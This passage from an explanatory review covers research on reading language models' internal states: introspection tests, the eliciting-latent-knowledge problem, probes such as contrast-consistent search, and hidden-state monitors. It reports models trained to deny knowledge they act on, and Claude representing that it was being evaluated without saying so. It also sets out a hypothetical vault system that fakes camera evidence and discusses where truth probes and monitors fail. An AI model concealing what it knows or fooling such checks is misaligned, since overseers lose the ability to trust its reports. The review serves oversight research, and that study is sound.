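The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain runs many specialized processes in parallel and that information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace they can all access. Gurnee and colleagues claim the J-space resembles such a workspace in function. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

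Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global neuronal workspace theory, find the parallel between the brain and the model impressive but incomplete. The brain's workspace depends on signals that loop back, while signals pass through a transformer's layers once per token. They grant that successive layers might serve the same function as these loops, and that each word the model writes feeds into its next step. They also point out that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events.

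Butlin, Shiller and colleagues question whether there is a single workspace. They accept that some representations are unusually accessible, but separate mechanisms might make them so. Because the J-lens selects directions with wide effects on output, finding that they also have wide effects inside the network is weaker evidence of a workspace than it looks. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that preferentially carry J-space content from one token to another, which Butlin and colleagues consider suggestive but inconclusive. The dispute matters less for world models, because a representation can help answer several questions whether or not it belongs to a single workspace.

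### Injecting a concept and asking about it

If a model's reports depend on its internal state, changing that state should change the reports. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised a test of this in 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey told models that a "thought" might have been injected into their activations, added the direction for a concept on some trials, and asked what they noticed. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injection and named the concept before writing anything that could have revealed the concept.

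Testing whether a model can detect an injected concept requires comparing how often it says yes on trials with and without an injection. A model that says yes on 40% of both kinds of trial has detected nothing. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) therefore counts a model as introspective only if it says yes more often after an injection. The paper tested 500 concepts on Gemma 3 27B, which did best among open models of similar size. With the layer and injection strength that worked best overall, the model detected 242 of the 500 concepts at least 32% of the time.

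Noticing an injection and naming it are different abilities. To measure naming alone, the same paper starts the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought. Gurnee and colleagues did the same with Claude. With no injection, Claude's most likely choice was "elephant", a word that was already in its J-space while it read the question. When they injected a word direction there instead, Claude named that word in the majority of trials. In a later run, it named the word 54% of the time, but only 9% after they switched off the heads that carry J-space content. Switching off random heads did not cause a similar drop.

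The elephant example is a reason to be cautious about trusting a model's reports. Claude named something that was in its J-space, but the claim that someone had injected it was false. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) includes two controls for other sources of such answers. In one, the concept word appears in the conversation, so the model could get it from there. In the other, a model reads a transcript of the test and judges whether a different model received an injection, which shows how much the wording alone leads models to answer yes. If introspection is content-agnostic, a model could notice a disturbance without knowing what it is about. Rubin and colleagues' test required only noticing the disturbance, since OLMo had to say which sentence they had disturbed.

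In these tests, unlike with ordinary questions, the researchers know which concept they injected, so they can check the model's answer. They inject one concept at a time, usually at a strength chosen to make it noticeable. Correctly naming "lightning" under those conditions is weak evidence that a model could report a fact it worked out itself, such as which of two towns is further north.

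## Eliciting latent knowledge: getting true answers about what a model internally represents

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to train a model to report what it internally represents as true, even when people can't directly check whether the report is correct. The problem is usually called ELK, after the paper's title.

### The diamond and the camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system that operates the locks and other devices of a vault with a diamond inside. Part of the system is a predictor, which takes the camera images so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted images look good to people. But some actions could replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the images would still look good.

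To find out, the owners could attach a second output to the predictor's hidden states and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Christiano and colleagues call this output a reporter. The owners can train it only on situations they understand well enough to know the answer. Two quite different reporters would do well on those situations. The *direct translator* translates the predictor's own representation of the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and images to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

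| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Could people label it for training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door stops the robber | Diamond is there | Diamond is there | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in full view | Diamond is gone | Diamond is gone | Yes |
| The robber hangs an obvious picture over the camera | Diamond is gone | Diamond is gone | Yes |
| The robber leaves a perfect fake | Diamond is gone | Diamond is there | No |

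The honest reporter and the human simulator both fit the training answers perfectly, so training on those answers doesn't favor the honest one. If people mislabel even one example, the human simulator fits slightly better because it reproduces the mistake.

Christiano and colleagues consider several possible remedies and look for a way each could fail. For example, the person operating the vault could label the data and include tricks that other people would miss. But a reporter could then simulate a more careful person who checks for every trick humans can think of, and it would still miss a trick that relies on physics nobody understands.

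Another remedy is to favour simple reporters. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only the definitions of a few concepts. However, if the predictor represents the room atom by atom, translating that into "diamond" could be more complicated than modelling human reasoning. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats limiting the reporter's computation as more promising, since the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. It leaves open the possibility that this could succeed with the right training data.

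These counterexamples are deliberately hypothetical. The researchers want a method that works however the predictor reasons, so one plausible failure is enough to reject a proposal. We can't infer from these counterexamples how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

### What a truthful reporter needs from a world model

A reporter can succeed only if three things are true of the predictor's world model:

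- **Presence.** The hidden states represent the fact in question.
- **Hard cases.** They also represent it in situations that people can't check, and in much the same form.
- **Transfer.** A readout fitted to questions with known answers still reads the same fact when the questions change.

Decoding and intervention tests give evidence about whether a model represents a fact. The clearest evidence that a model can represent such facts and use them comes from edits to a model's internal Othello board. These tests provide less evidence about hard cases, which are better tested with unfamiliar inputs. For instance, the taxi model's position signal weakened on a kind of ride that was almost absent from its training. To test whether a probe transfers to new kinds of question, researchers have to leave whole kinds of question out of its training. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out countries, their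 place probe's error more than doubled.

No reporter can recover a fact that the model doesn't represent. If the model does represent the fact but the reporter's training doesn't transfer to the new question, a better reporter might find it. A wrong answer looks the same in both cases. The orbit model's poor force predictions showed that brief fine-tuning can fail for either reason.

### Searching for truth without labels

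Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in the model's hidden states that satisfies this constraint.

CCS takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and runs the model on it twice, once with "Yes" attached and once with "No". It subtracts the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from each of them, and does the same for the "No" texts, to stop the probe from simply reading the last word. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to make this sum small:

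(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ for every question leaves the sum unchanged but reverses all the answers, so the researchers still had to decide which end of the direction meant "true", and they chose the one that gave the higher accuracy.

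Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for bias towards one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 82% on the same model. We would hope for this from a method that reads knowledge instead of output, though the wrong answers didn't reduce the accuracy of most of the other models.

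### Why logical consistency is not enough

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the CCS objective can't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, and write h = 1 if it has the property and h = 0 if not. Now let

p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h.

The two probabilities always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the objective are zero. A probe that detects whether the number of words is even is therefore a perfect solution. The proof doesn't show that training would find this probe, because a linear probe may be unable to read the property from the hidden states, depending on which features are prominent there.

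The researchers therefore tested the effect of adding prominent features to prompts. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS and two other unsupervised methods fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes identified the added word every time.

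A second experiment is closer to the diamond example. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone agrees with and gave her opinion of each review, which was chosen at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. When the prompt described only her general view, almost half of the CCS probes still learned to predict her opinion of the texts to which that view applied.

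The prompts were contrived, and the effect was as clear in an instruction-tuned model only when Alice's statements were much more emphatic. But a probe that reports Alice's opinion is a human simulator on a small scale, which is the failure Christiano and colleagues feared. Requiring the probe's answers to follow more rules of logic probably wouldn't fix this, because a sensible person's opinions are mostly consistent too. A capable model presumably represents the views of many people, and each person's views would pass a consistency test about as well as the truth.

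*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the problem to the subtraction step. This step removes the most prominent difference between the "Yes" and "No" texts, and CCS then treats the next most prominent difference as knowledge.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Researchers can use labels for easy questions to train a probe to identify true answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested how well such a probe generalises in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of questions to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he would say that 23 + 45 = 78 is true.

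The main test trained a probe on Alice's easiest questions and applied it to Bob's hardest ones. On Alice's questions, the correct answer is the same as what the model is about to say, so the probe could learn to track either one. The two can differ only on Bob's questions, so researchers need those to tell which one the probe learned.

The researchers scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A probe that followed Bob's errors scored 0.53, and one that read Alice's knowledge on her own hard questions scored 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79, about three quarters of the way up:

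(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

The table gives this share for several methods, as calculated from unrounded scores.

| Method | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Labelled probe, comparing both possible answers | 75% |
| Labelled probe, reading only the end of the question | 68% |
| CCS, fitted to Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS, fitted to all questions | 15% |

The best method recovered 89% when the probe didn't also have to generalize from easy questions to hard ones. CCS got much worse when it could use all the questions, even though its supposed advantage was that it could learn from unlabelled hard questions. On Mistral 7B, varying the wording of the prompts also reduced CCS's share from 67% to about zero, while the best labelled method dropped only from 87% to 83%.

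The results also depend on which layer the probe reads. In the middle layers, probes trained on Alice's questions mostly still gave the correct answer for Bob. In later layers they sometimes matched the model's false output, perhaps because those layers are already computing that output.

When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on Bob's questions with the correct labels, it recovered 98% of the gap. The truth was therefore almost as easy to read for Bob as for Alice, and most of the drop to 75% came from training the probe on other questions.

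This setting is easier than the vault in an important way, because the models were trained to give correct answers whenever Alice was in the prompt. That training directly rewarded keeping the truth available. Nobody can give the vault's predictor correct answers about thefts that people can't detect. Bob's errors also followed simple rules, such as looking for negation words, and such rules may be easier to tell apart from the truth than a good model of what people believe.

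Mallen and colleagues also tried to flag untrustworthy answers without working out the correct ones. They recorded how the probes at all layers usually responded to Alice's easy questions, then looked for departures from that pattern. This method separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. It still scored around 0.8 on three datasets where Bob's answers differed little from Alice's, so it may partly have been detecting his name.

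### New inputs and new models

Deployed monitors must handle new kinds of input and new versions of the model. Most of the evidence from 2026 comes from probes for harmful requests, but the same question of transfer applies to truth probes. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning.

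The direction separating safe from unsafe requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by less than 0.03 on the original prompts. This is less surprising given that when a direction turns by an angle θ, a share cos θ of the separation remains along the old direction, and cos 35° is 0.82.

The probes did worse on prompts from another source, where they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. They beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on the original prompts, but by as little as 0.03 for some models on the new ones. Tsatsos also cites work from 2026 in which probes for malicious inputs relied on trigger words and failed on new kinds of input.

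A truth probe could go wrong in the same way by detecting whether a statement *sounds* true. The probe would then be another human simulator, and this would be hard to notice on easy questions, where statements that sound true usually are true. Truth probes therefore also need to be compared with a classifier given only the text.

### Getting a model to reveal a secret

Sometimes asking a model differently is enough to elicit what it knows. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. They recovered it both by questioning the model and by reading its hidden states.

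*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to act on a fact while denying that they knew it. One model replied as if the user were a woman, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The most effective way to expose this knowledge was to write the beginning of the model's answer and let the model finish it, which requires no access to hidden states.

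These secrets are short facts that the model can easily put into words. The same method might not work for a fact that the model uses but represents only in parts of its hidden state that don't affect its reports. The auditor's opening words also influence the rest of the answer, and in the vault scenario nobody could check whether that answer was true.

*MechELK* (2026) locates parts of the hidden state that seem to carry a fact, intervenes to check that they aren't just correlated with it, and then changes the hidden state to elicit the fact. It reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's output was wrong or evasive. But researchers must know the right answer to call an output wrong, so this figure too comes from questions people can check.

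### Models that read other models

A probe answers one question fixed in advance, and even the propositional probes that turn hidden states into statements about Greg and Laura need a list of possible facts. Researchers have therefore begun to train language models to read hidden states and describe them in ordinary language. *Split Personality Training* (2026) names two such systems, LatentQA and Activation Oracles, but proposes training a second persona inside the model rather than training a separate model to read its states. It argues that the persona has direct access to those states, and cites work in which models explained their own computations better than other models did.

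If a reader learns from questions with known answers, it faces the same ambiguity as the reporter in the vault. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train theirs without such answers. Their method uses two copies of the model under study:

1. One copy receives a hidden state and writes a description of it.
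2. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state.
3. Training rewards both for making the rebuilt state close to the original.

The score doesn't depend on what people find convincing, which removes one reason for a reader to become a human simulator. Training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative during training. Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model represented that it was being tested without saying so. The researchers confirmed their findings by other methods.

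The training objective barely rewards the reader for mentioning a fact that accounts for little of the variation in the hidden states, even if the fact is important. Suppose that "the diamond is a fake" lies along one direction, perpendicular to everything else, and accounts for 0.1% of the variation. Leaving it out of the description makes the reconstruction worse by only 0.1% of that variation, however much the fact matters to the diamond's owner. This matters for ELK because a description that mentions no problem is only weak evidence that there is none.

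### Facts that no prediction needed

All of these methods assume that the model represents the fact in question. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must represent tampering, because otherwise it couldn't predict what the camera shows afterwards. The argument works if the tampering leaves some trace in the images. In one of their examples, a robber puts a fake picture in front of the camera, and the picture later rips. A predictor that no longer represented the picture would not predict the rip.

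A perfect fake leaves no trace. Next-token coarsening merges states that allow the same next observation, but later observations can still force a model to keep them apart, as they do for cells 2 and 3 on the five-cell line. For a fake that no image will ever expose, the condition is much stronger:

P(all later images | real diamond, actions) = P(all later images | fake diamond, actions), for every sequence of actions.

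If a deception produces exactly the same images as the real situation, training a model to predict images never rewards it for distinguishing the two. The difference may then be missing from the model's hidden states, in which case no reporter could retrieve it. The argument that the predictor must represent what really happened is therefore weakest for the most successful deceptions.

The predictor may still represent the fact. It receives the actions that led to the swap, and networks often keep more than their task requires, as the model of web-server logs did with its running count. But networks can also lose details. The planning models, for example, lost track of a crown already in its place. Researchers therefore have to test for the fact in each case.

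Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure of ELK only if the model internally represents the right one. Missing facts therefore fall outside their problem, but they still leave the diamond's owner without a true answer. A probe makes this worse because it gives an answer even when the model doesn't represent the fact. That answer will probably depend on whatever correlated with the right answer in training, such as how the diamond looks.

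Changing what the model has to predict might help. If the training data included readings from a scale under the diamond, or the results of later inspections by a jeweller, a real diamond and a fake would no longer produce the same data. The orbit experiments suggest that this can work, since a network came to represent force when its prediction task required something equivalent. Christiano and colleagues are wary of protecting the vault with ever more sensors, because a capable system might learn to fool those too. In training, though, the extra readings would serve only to make representing the difference useful for prediction.

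A general-purpose language model is trained on such varied text that few general facts are useless to it. There is more reason to worry that it won't represent the details of one situation, such as whether code it has just written contains a flaw that no later text will mention.

### Hidden-state monitors in practice

Developers have a growing reason to read hidden states, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

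Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect hidden states directly. Anthropic's interpretability team also investigates cases in which models have misbehaved, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. But the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many AI monitoring techniques as new, and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

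An unreliable probe can still be useful as a second check on a model's answers. Mallen and colleagues point out that it needn't be more accurate than the model, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose a model answers 5% of yes-or-no questions wrongly, a probe is wrong on 20%, and their errors are independent. Both are wrong on only 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of questions, and they disagree on 23%. If people could settle those disagreements, they would remove four fifths of the model's errors by checking fewer than a quarter of its answers. But people can't settle every disagreement in the cases ELK is about. And if the probe copies the model's output, as some later-layer probes did, the check adds nothing because the two agree on the wrong answers.

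### Whether to call it a belief

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated. "Believed" is a natural word here, but it implies more than a successful readout. A person who believes a bridge is closed will take another road, warn a friend and expect delays. The belief combines with other beliefs and guides behaviour in situations that have little else in common.

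An internal state that serves only one task has some of these features. Othello-GPT's internal board can be right or wrong about a disc, and editing it changes the model's next moves. One could reasonably call this a belief with a very narrow range, just as some people say that an insect believes there is food nearby. The objection is that we attribute beliefs mainly to predict what someone will do next, and knowing that Othello-GPT represents a disc as "mine" lets us predict only its moves.

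The word "belief" matters for oversight because someone who hears that a model believes the diamond is gone will expect it to say so, stop guarding the empty case and answer related questions accordingly. Those expectations aren't justified if the model uses its representation of the theft only to predict camera images. It would be safer to say that the model represents the theft when predicting images, and to keep "belief" for states that have been shown to guide other behaviour.

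The quirky models come somewhat closer to having beliefs. Mallen and colleagues call what they found *context-independent knowledge* because the correct answer remained readable even where training had taught the model to say something else, so it can't just be a representation of the model's upcoming output. This doesn't show that the model used the answer for anything when Bob was in the prompt, and a belief that never affects behaviour would be strange. The model that denied knowing the user's gender is a better candidate in this respect, since its replies depended on the gender it denied knowing.

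A probe may also find a belief that belongs to a character rather than to the model. A model that reads about Alice represents both her opinion and the evidence against it, and it can write convincingly from her point of view. Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to still have difficulty separating a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates. One way to tell them apart is to change the task so that Alice's opinion no longer helps, for example by asking the model to predict what will happen instead of what she will say. If the state the probe found still guides the answer, the case for attributing the belief to the model is stronger.
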